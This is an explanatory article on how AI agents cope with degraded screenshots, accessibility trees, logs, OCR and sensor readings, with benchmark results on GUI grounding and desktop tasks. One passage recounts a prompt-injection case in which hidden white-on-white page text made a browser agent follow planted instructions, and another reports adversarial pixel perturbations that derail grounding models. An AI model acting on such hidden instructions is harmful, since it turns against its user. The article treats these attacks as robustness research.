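# How AI agents perform when their screenshots, page text and sensor readings are degraded

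## What an agent perceives and how that goes wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model carries out a task over many steps, choosing each action based on the result of the last one. Computer-use agents click and type in desktop applications, browser agents navigate websites, coding agents run commands in a terminal, and robot policies move an arm or a vehicle. The model perceives its environment only through the images, text or numbers it receives at each step, so all its actions depend on them.

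What an agent receives is called an observation, and each kind of observation (the screenshot, the page's code, the output of a command) is an observation channel. Channels are often faulty in ordinary use. Software shrinks a screenshot to save money and the small print disappears, a web developer leaves a button without a name, or a log runs past its length limit and loses the line with the error. A corrupted observation misstates or omits part of the true state while the task and the environment stay the same. This definition excludes much of what people loosely call noise. For example, a pop-up covering a button changes the environment, and a sharp screenshot shows it accurately, but a screenshot too small for anyone to read the pop-up's text is a corrupted observation. Test suites tend to mix corrupted observations with changes in the environment. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues,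 2026) includes both a blur filter and an incoming phone call in its list of 42 disturbances.

### The observation model

Decision theory has a standard description of an agent in this position, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At step t the environment is in some state s, which for a web shop includes the contents of the basket, the half-loaded script and the order record on the server. The agent never receives s. It receives an observation o, chooses an action a, and the action moves the environment to a new state:

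> oₜ ~ Z(o | sₜ)
>
> aₜ = π(task, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)
>
> sₜ₊₁ ~ T(s | sₜ, aₜ)

Z(o | s) is the probability of receiving observation o when the true state is s, π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and T gives the probabilities of the next state. This use of Z follows *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026). Older texts such as *A Method for Speeding Up Value Iteration* (2013) use Z for the set of possible observations and let the probability of an observation depend on the last action as well. This dependence matters for screens, since zooming in or hovering over a menu changes what the next image contains.

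*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes two extremes, one where the agent knows the state exactly at every step and one where it receives the same uninformative observation whatever the state. Screen agents fall between the two, and how much they can observe changes within a single session. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, for instance, only a screenshot or a zoom has to return an image, and a click or a keystroke may return just the text "OK". The agent gets the same "OK" whether the click hit the right button or the wrong one. If it makes several clicks in a row with only these replies, it can't see their effects until it takes the next screenshot.

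The policy above takes in the whole history of observations because the best action in a POMDP typically depends on all of it, not only on the latest observation. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) starts from the difficulty that writing down such a policy can take exponential space. Developers of real agents shorten the history. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIENCEBOARD*, a benchmark built on scientific software, gave their agents a memory made of the most recent observations. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, describes a browser agent after a year of running it commercially. The agent keeps only the newest snapshot of the page and short notes that the model writes about each step. This keeps costs flat, but if the model misreads an order number and records it in the notes, the error remains after the snapshot is gone, and the agent can no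 longer check the number against the page.

How much should one observation move the agent's estimate of the state? The textbook answer is a belief b, a probability for each possible state, which the agent updates after every step:

> b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Suppose a document is equally likely to be saved or unsaved, and a "Saved" banner appears 95% of the time when it is saved and 5% of the time when it is not. An agent that sees the banner should put the probability of "saved" at 95%. Now suppose the screenshot is stale and shows a banner left over from an earlier save, so that the banner appears 95% of the time in either state. It then carries no information, and the probability should stay at 50%, but an agent that still assumes the original rates will put it at 95%. Language models do not run this calculation explicitly, but it separates two kinds of damage that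 are easy to confuse. The corruption removes information, which the agent can recover only through another channel. The agent also trusts what is left as much as before, so it sees no reason to check.

### How each channel reaches the model

To produce a screenshot, the operating system or browser renders the window as pixels, and a capture tool copies them at one instant, possibly before the page has finished loading. The application or the model provider's server then resizes the copy. Finally, the model's image encoder cuts it into square patches and turns each patch into a token, the unit in which a language model takes its input. Anthropic's models use patches of 28×28 pixels. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives limits of 1,568 pixels per side and 1,568 patches per image for the standard tier of models. A 1920×1080 screen would need 69 × 39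 = 2,691 patches, so the model gets it at 1456×819, with 58% of the original pixels.

The usual fault is therefore lost detail. Vardanyan singles out calendar widgets, where day cells are often only 24 pixels wide and screenshot-driven agents repeatedly miss their targets. After the resize, such a cell is 18 pixels wide, and a single token covers parts of several days. How much detail is lost depends on settings that the end user never changes. Anthropic's high-resolution tier accepts the same screen at full size. OpenAI uses 32×32 patches and lets the developer choose a level of detail. For its GPT-6 Astra model, the "low" level fits every image within 512×512 pixels, which shrinks a 1920×1080 screen to 512×288 and the calendar cell to about 6 pixels wide. OpenAI recommends the "original" level for computer use, and lists small text and precise spatial localisation among the known weaknesses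 of its vision models.

Resizing can also make clicks miss. The model returns click positions in the coordinates of the image it processed. The centre of a 1920×1080 screen is at (960, 540), but in the smaller image it is at (728, 410). If the software passes those coordinates to the mouse without converting them, the click lands 232 pixels too far left and 130 too high, even though the model identified the right spot. The patch limit can force a resize even when both sides are within the edge limit, and Anthropic says that overlooking this is the most common cause of misaligned coordinates. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, written for the Claude 4.6 models, describes the service shrinking images out of the developer's view. The interface now rejects oversized screenshots from the computer-use tools with an error, so the developer has to shrink them and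 should at least know the ratio.

The accessibility tree exists for people who use screen readers. The browser or operating system builds it from the interface's code by dropping decorative markup, connecting each label to its field, and listing elements with a role ("button", "textbox"), a name and a state. A tool then numbers the entries. Because the agent reads the tree as text and refers to elements by number instead of by pixel position, it avoids blur from resized screenshots and errors in coordinates. In Vardanyan's example, a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes over 100 lines of HTML but two entries in the tree.

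The accessibility tree contains only what developers put there. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026), which examines data sets used to train such agents, calls the tree "an artefact of developer diligence". WebAIM, an accessibility organisation that scans a million home pages for errors, found missing form labels on 48.2% of them and empty buttons on 29.6% in its 2025 edition. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, an article by a web agency, gives 51% and 30.6% for 2026. A page is counted if it has even one such fault, so these figures do not show what share of elements is affected, and an agent may never need the faulty element. Still, an agent that visits many sites will meet these faults regularly. Applications that draw on a canvas, such as Google Sheets and Figma, expose no individual elements for the drawn part. Element numbers can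 also change between snapshots, so the number 10 may belong to "Cancel" in one and "Delete" in the next. If the tree does not record which window is on top, the agent may click a control behind an open dialog.

The browser parses a page's HTML into a tree of elements, scripts change that tree as the page runs, and a tool converts the current version back into HTML text for the agent. Very little is lost in this process, but the text is long, so builders shorten it before the model reads it. The usual fault is that they cut the element the task depends on along with the clutter.

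Some systems combine channels. Sun and colleagues tested their agents with screenshots alone, with the tree alone, with both, and with set-of-marks, in which software draws numbered boxes on the screenshot so that the model can name a number instead of giving a position. The boxes solve the coordinate problem on sparse pages, but Vardanyan reports that on dense pages the labels overlap until the screenshot is unreadable.

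Terminal output can reach an agent incomplete or garbled, even though it looks like the cleanest channel. A command writes bytes to two streams, one for results and one for errors. The agent's software collects them, decodes them as characters, strips the codes that set colours and cursor positions, and usually caps the length. The cap is the most common problem, because it keeps only the beginning or end of a long build log. Wrong decoding garbles characters, and software that collects only the results stream makes a failed command look like one that succeeded without printing anything. GUI studies provide little evidence on these problems. Wu and colleagues left terminal and file-system work out of their benchmark and note that it may fail in different ways.

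Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into text by finding the regions that contain writing, reading the characters in each, and putting the pieces in order. Agents meet OCR output when they open scanned documents, and some screen agents run OCR on their own screenshots. Its typical error is a substitution, such as a 1 for an l or an 8 for a 3, and in a table or a two-column page it may join words that do not belong together. Unlike a blurred image, the output doesn't show which characters were hard to read, and any confidence scores from the recogniser have often been lost by the time the text reaches the agent.

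Robots also use sensor values for joint angles, gripper width, force, distance, and the estimated position of an object. An electronic component measures a physical quantity, a converter turns the signal into a number, and software uses a calibration to relate that number to the robot's frame of reference. Random scatter is the usual fault, and it is mild because averaging several readings reduces it. Averaging does not correct a constant offset from a bad calibration, or a sensor that has stopped working and keeps reporting its last value. Robot policies usually take in camera images too, which can suffer from glare, darkness and dirt on the lens.

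### Four kinds of fault, and the matter of intent

The faults of all these channels fall into four groups.

| Kind of fault | State of the observation | Ordinary causes |
|---|---|---|
| Lost detail | The element is present but too coarse to tell from its neighbours | Shrunken screenshot, dark camera image, scattered sensor readings |
| Missing parts | Something that exists is absent | Unnamed button, canvas drawing, capped log, cut HTML |
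| Altered content | A definite value is present and false | OCR substitution, stale snapshot, wrong label, frozen sensor |
| Misplaced coordinates | The element is described correctly at the wrong position | Unconverted resize, ignored display scaling, badly calibrated camera |

The grouping is useful because the faults differ in how easily an agent can notice them. Blur is visible in the image itself, and an agent with a zoom tool can ask for a closer view. Omissions are harder to notice because an incomplete list looks like a shorter complete one, unless the software marks the cut. When the software in Vardanyan's agent trims a page snapshot, it leaves a line giving the range of entries removed, and the agent can request them. Altered content has no such marker. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* counts uninformative labels with a keyword list, which the paper says misses a description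 that is "fluent but wrong". A model reading that label has no better chance of catching the error unless another channel contradicts it. An agent usually discovers misplaced coordinates only after acting on them, when the next screenshot shows that nothing happened or that the wrong thing did.

Any of these faults can be an accident or an attack. White text on a white background is sometimes a styling mistake, but Vardanyan relates that researchers at the browser company Brave used it to hide instructions in web pages and got Perplexity's Comet browser to act on them. The agent's observation can be identical in both cases, with only the source differing. Accidental corruption is unrelated to what the agent is about to do, so it makes sense to measure average damage over the faults that occur in practice. An attacker searches for the one alteration that produces a particular wrong action,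 so the worst case matters, and a small average loss under blur is no evidence of safety against attacks. Experimenters who deliberately add faults to test robustness are still simulating accidents. The distinction is not always clear, however. Wu and colleagues describe their disturbances as common and non-adversarial, yet the list includes fake search bars and deceptive video thumbnails, which are designed to mislead people.

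### Measuring the damage

The basic method is a paired comparison, in which the same agent attempts the same task once with clean observations and once with corrupted ones. Tasks vary widely in difficulty, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison. Any remaining difference in performance comes from the corruption and the agent's randomness, since most agents behave differently from run to run even on identical input.

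A drop in success can be reported in percentage points or as relative degradation, which is the drop divided by the clean success rate, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Wu and colleagues measured an agent called Self-Operating Computer at 85.6% on clean tasks and 71.4% on disturbed ones, and another called WebVoyager at 31.3% and 17.9%. WebVoyager lost slightly fewer points (13.4 against 14.2), but it lost more than two fifths of its successes, while Self-Operating Computer lost about a sixth. Percentage points give an operator the number of additional failures per hundred tasks. Relative degradation is better for comparing agents of different strength, but it becomes erratic when the clean score is low, because a drop of only two points, from 4% to 2%, counts as 50% degradation.

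Measured performance also depends on how success is defined and judged. The scores above use Pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent, a fall in single-attempt success from 90% to 70% would lower Pass@3 only from 99.9% to 97.3%, so Pass@3 can understate the decline for someone who gets one attempt. To judge success, Sun and colleagues check the internal state of the software after the run, while Wu and colleagues have a language model assess the recorded run. They found that the model agreed with human annotators in 94.44% of cases, which is accurate enough to measure a drop of 14 points but not a drop of two.

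An average can also stay the same while many individual outcomes change, so some studies report a flip rate, the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction between the clean and corrupted runs. If 24 of 200 tasks go from success to failure under corruption and 18 go from failure to success, the flip rate is 21% and the net drop is 3 points. If the split is 36 to 6, the flip rate is still 21% but the net drop is 15 points. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the tasks that flipped and tests whether the split is more lopsided than chance would make it. The result is not significant in the first case and is clearly significant in the second. The flip rate in the first case is hard to interpret without a control, since running the clean version twice would also flip some outcomes.

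Each of these figures describes one strength of corruption. Repeating the comparison at several strengths gives a sensitivity curve, which plots success against, say, image size or the fraction of the accessibility tree removed. A gradual slope lets a developer give up some accuracy to lower the cost, while a sharp drop means there is a setting below which the agent should not run. Curves for different corruptions are hard to compare because they have different horizontal axes. Halving the resolution and deleting half the accessibility tree are both "50%", but they are not necessarily equally severe.

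Finally, an experiment can test single steps or whole tasks. In a single-step test, the model gets one observation and has to produce one correct answer, such as the position of a button. Failures are easy to attribute, and thousands of cases are easy to run. A whole-task test is closer to real use because errors can accumulate and the agent can correct them, but it is often unclear whether perception, planning or chance caused a failure.

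### What a small loss per step does to a long task

Single-step losses look harmless until one multiplies them out. If each step succeeds with probability p and every error is fatal, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, each step fails for good with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the task succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ. For 20 steps:

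| Success per step | No errors recovered | Half of errors recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% |
| 90% | 12% | 36% |

A corruption that lowers accuracy by five points on a single-step test thus lowers success over the whole task by about 24 points, with or without recovery. The relative drop is about 66% without recovery and 41% with it. Recovering half the errors helps the weaker agent exactly as much as raising its per-step accuracy from 90% to 95%.

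The arithmetic assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened on earlier steps, that every error has the same chance of repair, and that repairs use no extra steps. Corrupted observations violate these assumptions, which can make the estimates too low or too high. Errors may cluster in certain tasks, which raises the share of tasks completed without recovery. If half of all tasks use large, clear interfaces where no step ever fails, and the other half run at 90% per step, the average per-step success is still 95%, but 56% of tasks succeed without recovery instead of 36%. Errors that repeat within a task lower the figures in the recovery column. An agent that misread a label because the screenshot was too small will probably misread it again on the second attempt. Vardanyan's instructions to his agent forbid repeating a failed action and tell it to try another element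 or another tool, which seems a sensible way to avoid repeating the error. Repairs also use up steps, which evaluations cap. Wu and colleagues allowed ten per run, so an agent that needs eight steps for a clean run has room for one wrong click and one correction.

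## Finding one element in a degraded screenshot

Before an agent can click a button, its model has to locate it, a step researchers call grounding. In a grounding test, the model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the print menu" and returns a point or a box, which counts as a hit if it falls inside the right element. Because the test has only one step, it measures how much a degraded screenshot reduces accuracy before planning or error recovery can affect the result.

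Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tested how well three open models find an element in a degraded screenshot. The models, SeeClick, OS-Atlas and UGround, have about seven billion parameters each. The screenshots came from ScreenSpot-v2, a standard collection from phones, desktops and websites in which each target is either text or an icon. The researchers applied random pixel noise, Gaussian blur, colour jitter and altered contrast. Separately, they reduced the pixel budget, the maximum number of pixels that the software passes to the model. The software shrinks any screenshot that exceeds this budget.

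### What a small pixel budget costs

The filters lowered scores only slightly, by at most 5.27 percentage points (OS-Atlas under blur). The small pixel budget lowered OS-Atlas's score by 37 points (from 82.33% to 44.85%) and UGround's by 17 (from 86.81% to 70.20%). SeeClick ran only at the small budget, which matches its normal input size, and scored 52.07%. OS-Atlas scored 30 points higher than SeeClick when given a large image but 7 points lower at SeeClick's image size.

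| Target | OS-Atlas, high → low budget | UGround, high → low budget |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, text | 94.1% → 72.4% | 96.2% → 94.5% |
| Phone, icon | 73.0% → 41.2% | 83.9% → 70.1% |
| Desktop, text | 92.8% → 48.5% | 94.9% → 85.1% |
| Desktop, icon | 66.4% → 26.4% | 75.7% → 55.0% |
| Web, text | 89.3% → 43.2% | 91.9% → 65.8% |
| Web, icon | 78.3% → 37.4% | 78.3% → 50.7% |

UGround lost about 21 points on icons and 13 on text, even though letters have the finest strokes. OS-Atlas lost 37 to 38 points on both, but it started lower on icons, so it lost 52% of its icon hits and 41% of its text hits. A word may still be recognisable from its length and surroundings when an icon no longer is, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

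Both models lost least on phones and most on websites. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because phone interfaces are simpler. Target size probably matters too. On a phone screen of 1170×2532 pixels, a standard 44-point button is 132 pixels wide, and the small budget shrinks it to 34. Desktop icons start out smaller, so they can lose less detail before becoming hard to recognize.

The paper's small budget of "256x784 pixels" means 256 tokens of 784 pixels each, not an image's width and height. The image encoder in Qwen2-VL, the model family that OS-Atlas and UGround build on, turns each 28×28 block of pixels into one token. The budget is therefore 200,704 pixels, the area of a 448×448 image.

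A 1920×1080 screen has 2,073,600 pixels, so it has to lose about 90% of them. Width and height each shrink by the square root of the ratio:

> √(200,704 / 2,073,600) = 448 / 1440 ≈ 0.31

The model receives the screen at roughly 597×336 pixels, which leaves a 16-pixel toolbar icon 5 pixels wide. Few icons are recognisable at that size, and a printer, a floppy disk and a clipboard all become a grey square with some darker pixels. One token now covers 90×90 pixels of the original screen, enough for three or four toolbar icons side by side. To click the right one, the model has to locate it to within a fifth of a token's width. At full size, the icon would be more than half a token wide.

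Mild blur leaves much more for the model to work with. If an icon consists of alternating light and dark lines that repeat every p pixels, a Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ (its width in pixels) leaves this fraction of the contrast:

> remaining contrast = exp(−2π²σ² / p²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 leaves 29% of the contrast in lines that repeat every four pixels. The lines are faint but still present, and the icon covers as much of the image as before. In the shrunken screenshot, each pixel spans 3.2 original pixels, so patterns that repeat more often than every 6.4 original pixels are lost, and enlarging the image afterwards can't bring them back.

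These results don't show that blur is harmless in general. Zhao and colleagues compare drastically shrunk screenshots with filtered ones, but they do not report how strong the filters were. A blur with σ = 3 pixels would leave about 1% of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 6.4 pixels. In practice, software routinely shrinks screenshots drastically, while blurred screenshots are rare.

In the same experiment, Zhao and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks. They changed each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels to move the image encoder's output as far as possible from its output on the original. At the high budget, the attacks made OS-Atlas miss 59% of the targets it otherwise hit, and UGround 41%. At the low budget, the figures were 63% and 71%. OS-Atlas had lost only about 5 points under the worst of the four filters, so the filter results would have been a poor guide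 to its security. The attack results also suggest that a smaller image can make a model easier to attack, at least for UGround.

### Zoomed and restyled pages

An element can also shrink without any fault in the capture, because the user has zoomed out or chosen a smaller font. Wang and colleagues tested changes of this kind in GUI-Perturbed. They took 390 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded website visits with the pages saved, and had a browser draw each page in four versions:

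- unchanged;
- at 70% zoom;
- with font sizes cut by a fifth, though not below 11 pixels;
- restyled, with a randomly chosen visual theme and the buttons in a different order.

Reviewers checked every step by hand and kept only those whose target was correct and unambiguous in all four versions. The screenshots show the page as it really looks, so they are not strictly corrupted observations. For the model, though, 70% zoom is much like a mild shrink, because a 16-pixel icon becomes about 11 pixels wide.

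UI-TARS-1.5-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after further training on interface data, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS after reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate clicks. All three models received direct instructions, which name the target ("click on 'Submit' button"), and relational ones, which locate it relative to another element ("click on the button above 'Email'"). Each model ran both with and without writing out its reasoning before answering. The table averages over these two modes and gives the net loss in points, with the flip rate in brackets. An asterisk marks a loss statistically significant at the 5% level.

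| Model and instruction | Clean hit rate | 70% zoom | Restyled | Smaller text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1, direct | 92.8% | 3.6* (10.3%) | 1.3 (9.7%) | 0.4 (4.2%) |
| GTA1, relational | 65.8% | 7.9* (21.5%) | −0.3 (21.5%) | 1.8 (16.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, direct | 86.9% | 3.3 (13.1%) | 2.8* (8.7%) | 0.1 (7.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, relational | 45.0% | 4.9* (16.4%) | 0.1 (19.1%) | 2.8 (14.4%) |
| UI-TARS, direct | 91.0% | 6.2* (13.1%) | 2.4 (11.2%) | −0.8 (6.9%) |
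| UI-TARS, relational | 35.0% | 5.4* (18.7%) | 1.0 (19.2%) | 0.0 (14.1%) |

Only zoom consistently hurt performance. With reasoning modes counted separately, each change had twelve comparisons, and the loss was significant in nine for zoom, one for restyling and none for smaller text. These losses are for a single click, and they compound when a task needs twenty. The wording of the instruction mattered far more than any visual change. On clean screenshots, relational instructions lowered the models' scores by 27 to 56 points.

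Restyling changed the outcome of 698 of 4,680 predictions, almost as many as zoom did (726), but it caused a much smaller net loss. Zoom turned 485 hits into misses and 241 misses into hits. Restyling turned 378 hits into misses and 320 misses into hits, so accuracy fell by only about one point. Those 378 new misses are still about 12% of the hits the models scored on the original pages. An operator who has verified that an agent clicks correctly on a particular set of pages will see about that share of the clicks fail after a similar redesign, while other clicks that used to fail will work.

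Wang and colleagues did not run the clean version twice, so it is unclear how many of these flips are due to chance. They report the unmodified UI-TARS in two tables, and its flip rate under zoom with direct instructions is 13.1% in one and 11.8% in the other, so the results are not perfectly repeatable. The smaller-text version gives a rough upper limit on chance flips. Its net effect is close to zero, and it flipped 4 to 8% of the direct cases and 14 to 17% of the relational ones, so randomness alone presumably accounts for no more than that. Zoom clearly exceeds this limit for direct instructions. For relational instructions it exceeds the limit only slightly, and much of the flipping may come from models guessing.

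The sample is also too small for a non-significant result to rule out a small loss. If 15% of the 390 pairs flip, or about 58, the standard error of the net loss is √58 / 390, or about two points. A loss has to reach roughly four points before the test will usually detect it. The restyling result is therefore compatible with a real loss of one or two points per click, and the overall split of 378 to 320 is in the same direction.

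Wang and colleagues conclude that zoom hurts performance because the models had memorised positions, since they clicked where the target had been at the original scale. But zoom shrinks the elements as well as moving them, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how an icon's position affects whether a model finds it. They pasted the same few icons onto ten sharp, high-resolution screenshots at 1,600 places each and recorded where five models missed them. Every model had weak regions, which differed from model to model. A larger model could do worse, with accuracy falling below 80% on 8% of the screen for the 8B version of Qwen3-VL and on 46% for the 32B version.

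The next experiment used ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder collection of screenshots from professional software with many small targets. Each screenshot was shifted horizontally or vertically, with anything pushed off one edge wrapped round to the opposite edge, so that the target moved but the content stayed the same. Moving targets into a weak region lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that kept the target in the same kind of region changed accuracy by less than one point.

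This would explain part of the two-way flipping in GUI-Perturbed, because shuffling buttons and rescaling the page move some targets into a model's weak regions and others out of them. It also means that a grounding score from fixed screenshots depends partly on where the targets happen to be.

### Training on perturbed pages

The obvious remedy is to train the model on the kinds of page it handles badly. Robotics has long used a version of this called domain randomisation, in which a simulator varies lighting and textures so that the robot learns to ignore them. Wang and colleagues tried the equivalent on UI-TARS. They used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights, in this case 0.042% of the parameters. The training sets held either 6,500 or about 25,000 examples and differed in which perturbations they contained. For comparison, another run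 used 25,000 examples of real interface data.

None of the training runs helped. Under direct instructions, zoom lowered the untrained model's score by 5.6 points and the trained versions' scores by 5.5 to 5.9. In every version, zoom turned about two hits into misses for each miss it corrected. More data made the results worse. The model trained on 25,000 examples scored 77.2% on zoomed pages with direct instructions, down from 85.3% before training, and it lost about six points on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2, which contains no perturbed pages. The real data didn't help either, which led Wang and colleagues to blame the training recipe rather than the examples.

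Wang and colleagues tested only one small-scale training method on one model, so training might still fix the problem, and they don't claim otherwise. Their baseline comparison suggests that reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate clicks may work better. GTA1, which was trained that way, did far better than the other two models on relational instructions. Even so, zoom lowered GTA1's score on these instructions by 7.9 points, the largest loss from a visual change in the study.

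In ScreenHaystack, Li and colleagues had more success with a narrower aim. They first showed that gaps in training data can cause weak regions. Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on artificial examples that left out one area of the screen, reached only 77.4% on a test covering the whole screen. Adding examples aimed at the gap raised this to 94.1%. They then cropped and padded real training screenshots so that the targets landed in the model's weak regions. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the model scored 50.3% before any fine-tuning, 59.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 60.4% with random cropping and 61.5% with the targeted version. Most of the gain came from ordinary training, and targeting added only about one point over random cropping. This small improvement may have come from repairing a fault that Li and colleagues had already located in that model.

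### Newer models

All the 7B models above are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may not share their weaknesses. In *ToolTok*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) resized test screenshots to 600, 1,000 or 1,400 pixels on the longer side. The 600-pixel results can be compared directly with the earlier ones, because a widescreen image of that width has 600×338 = 202,800 pixels, almost exactly the small pixel budget that Zhao and colleagues used.

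| Model | ScreenSpot-v2, original → 600 px | ScreenSpot-Pro, original → 600 px |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% → 80.9% | 46.6% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.7% → 83.2% | 51.4% → 31.3% |
| Holo2-4B | 88.9% → 81.7% | 57.9% → 41.0% |
| GUI-Actor-7B | 88.4% → 84.3% | 44.6% → 37.4% |

On ScreenSpot-v2 these models lost 4 to 9 points, where UGround had lost 17 and OS-Atlas 37. Two of them are smaller than 7B, so the improvement comes from the newer generation, not from size. On ScreenSpot-Pro, three of the four models lost 17 to 20 points from the same shrink, or between 29% and 39% of their hits. The loss is larger there because small icons become unreadable. If the original screen is 3840 pixels wide, a 16-pixel icon is only 2.5 pixels wide in a 600-pixel copy, and training can't recover its shape.

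GUI-Actor, which selects a patch of the image instead of writing out coordinates, had the smallest drop in score on both sets, although it also started with the lowest score on ScreenSpot-Pro. The ToolTok model moves a visible crosshair across the screen in steps of 500, 150 or 30 pixels until it reaches the target. Its score fell by 4 points on ScreenSpot-v2 and 12 on ScreenSpot-Pro.

More pixels did not always help. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 92.6% on ScreenSpot-v2 at 1,000 pixels but 88.1% at 1,400, which Wang and colleagues attributed to a mismatch with the image size used in training. On ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy rose with each increase in resolution, from 31.3% to 39.7% to 51.6%. The ToolTok experiments followed a Qwen3-VL guideline that normalises inputs to 1000×1000. If this means the images and not only the coordinates, the software enlarged the 600-pixel screenshots again before the model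 processed them. Enlarging them would not have restored the lost detail, but it would have given the models more tokens than OS-Atlas and UGround had, and some of the apparent progress would be due to that.

Shrinking a screenshot reduces every part equally, although most of a typical screen is empty. In *AQuaUI*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed about 30% of the image tokens selectively. Their method divides the screenshot into squares and keeps subdividing any square where brightness varies a lot, so it leaves a blank margin as one large square but splits a toolbar into squares of a single token. It then passes on one token per square, with its original position. Removing as many tokens by shrinking would require reducing the whole screenshot, including its icons, to 84% of its width and height.

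Across five grounding benchmarks, the three sizes of Qwen3-VL lost between 0.5 and 0.9 points on average. When Li and colleagues instead dropped 30% of the tokens at random, Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 11 points relative to its own clean scores. Their table prints the 32B model's clean scores beside that result, apparently by mistake. Another method, FastV, discards the tokens to which the model pays little attention in its early layers. It scored 25.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, against 39.5% for random dropping, so the model's attention was a poor guide to which parts of the screen it needed.

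Some individual losses were larger than the averages. MAI-UI-8B, a specialised interface model, fell from 64.5% to 59.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where targets are smallest. The older Qwen2-VL-7B lost 3.3 points on average. On ScreenSpot-v2, its score on phone screenshots dropped from 70.9% to 55.1%, while its desktop and web scores fell by less than two points. Under the small pixel budget, by contrast, phone scores fell least. The Qwen generations may differ partly because AQuaUI removes tokens before the image encoder in Qwen3-VL and after it in Qwen2-VL.

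Li and colleagues also tested two agents on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 multi-step phone tasks. With about 32% of the tokens removed, success fell from 70.7% to 68.1% for one agent and from 57.8% to 56.0% for the other. These drops of three tasks and two tasks were measured with a single random seed and could easily be chance. The results come from a variant that reuses the previous screenshot's subdivision, so that detail kept in one step does not vanish in the next. Without this reuse, each agent completed three fewer tasks.

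The most recent evidence comes from *GlassGround* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test for assistants in smart glasses that have to read a phone through a camera. Before testing camera images, the researchers shrank clean phone screenshots to the size at which the phone appears in the camera's picture. The average score of ten open models, most of them specialised for interfaces, fell from 94.8% to 85.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 97.2% to 90.1% and GPT-6 Luna from 95.8% to 86.6%. Jev 1.14, a commercial model built for fast structured output, fell from 83.6% to 31.0%. Recent models can thus still do badly on small images, and anyone who wants to know how a particular model copes has to measure it.

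Current models are therefore still sensitive to resolution, as Zhao and colleagues found for 7B models, but the size of the loss has changed. They lose something like 5 to 10 points on ordinary screens where OS-Atlas lost 37, and far more where the targets are tiny. The GUI-Perturbed results are harder to extrapolate because all three of its models descend from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Wang and colleagues tested no commercial agent. ScreenHaystack found weak regions in Qwen3-VL, so moved elements probably still cause flips a generation later, but the rate for the strongest models is unknown.

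GlassGround also qualifies the reassuring result for blur. Zhao and colleagues had left out camera effects because screenshots never pass through a lens. When Wang and colleagues photographed the phones through four headsets, indoors and out, the ten open models dropped to 48.5%. Shrinking, tilting and background together explained only about a third of the loss. The remaining 29 points or so presumably come from glare, blur, exposure and the moiré patterns that appear when a camera films a display. By comparison, blur lowered OS-Atlas's score by 5 points in the filter test.

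When a screenshot's only problem is that it is too small, a second look recovers much of the loss. Wang and colleagues cropped the area around each model's first guess, enlarged it and asked the model again. On the shrunken screenshots, this raised the ten open models from 85.4% to 92.2% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 90.1% to 96.5%. The crop came from the same shrunken image and added no detail, so much of the information that seemed to be missing was still there but too small for the models to use.

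## Screen resolution over whole desktop tasks

A grounding test ends after one click, so it can't show what an agent does after a miss. The agent may notice and try again, or it may open the wrong window and spend its remaining steps getting back. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 369 whole tasks in a real Ubuntu desktop with a browser, an office suite, an image editor and other programs. A script checks the result of each task, for example by inspecting the saved spreadsheet. People who had never seen the tasks completed 72.36% of them, while the best model completed 12.24%.

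Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs and found inaccurate clicks in more than three quarters of them. Agents often wrote a correct plan and then clicked beside the button. Some clicked the same spot repeatedly, and others opened a menu or program by accident and couldn't get back. Since so many failures came from clicking, the researchers also tested how much screenshot size mattered.

### OSWorld's shrunken screenshots

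Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model that accepted images, on about a tenth of the tasks. They shrank the 1920×1080 screenshots to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of their width and height, so the smallest measured 384×216. One version of the agent received only the screenshot and answered with coordinates. The other used set-of-marks, receiving a screenshot with numbered elements and a text list of those elements.

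With screenshots alone, success rose as the image got larger. With set-of-marks, shrinking the image to 0.4 scale (768×432) improved the agent's performance, but shrinking it further to 0.2 made it clearly worse.

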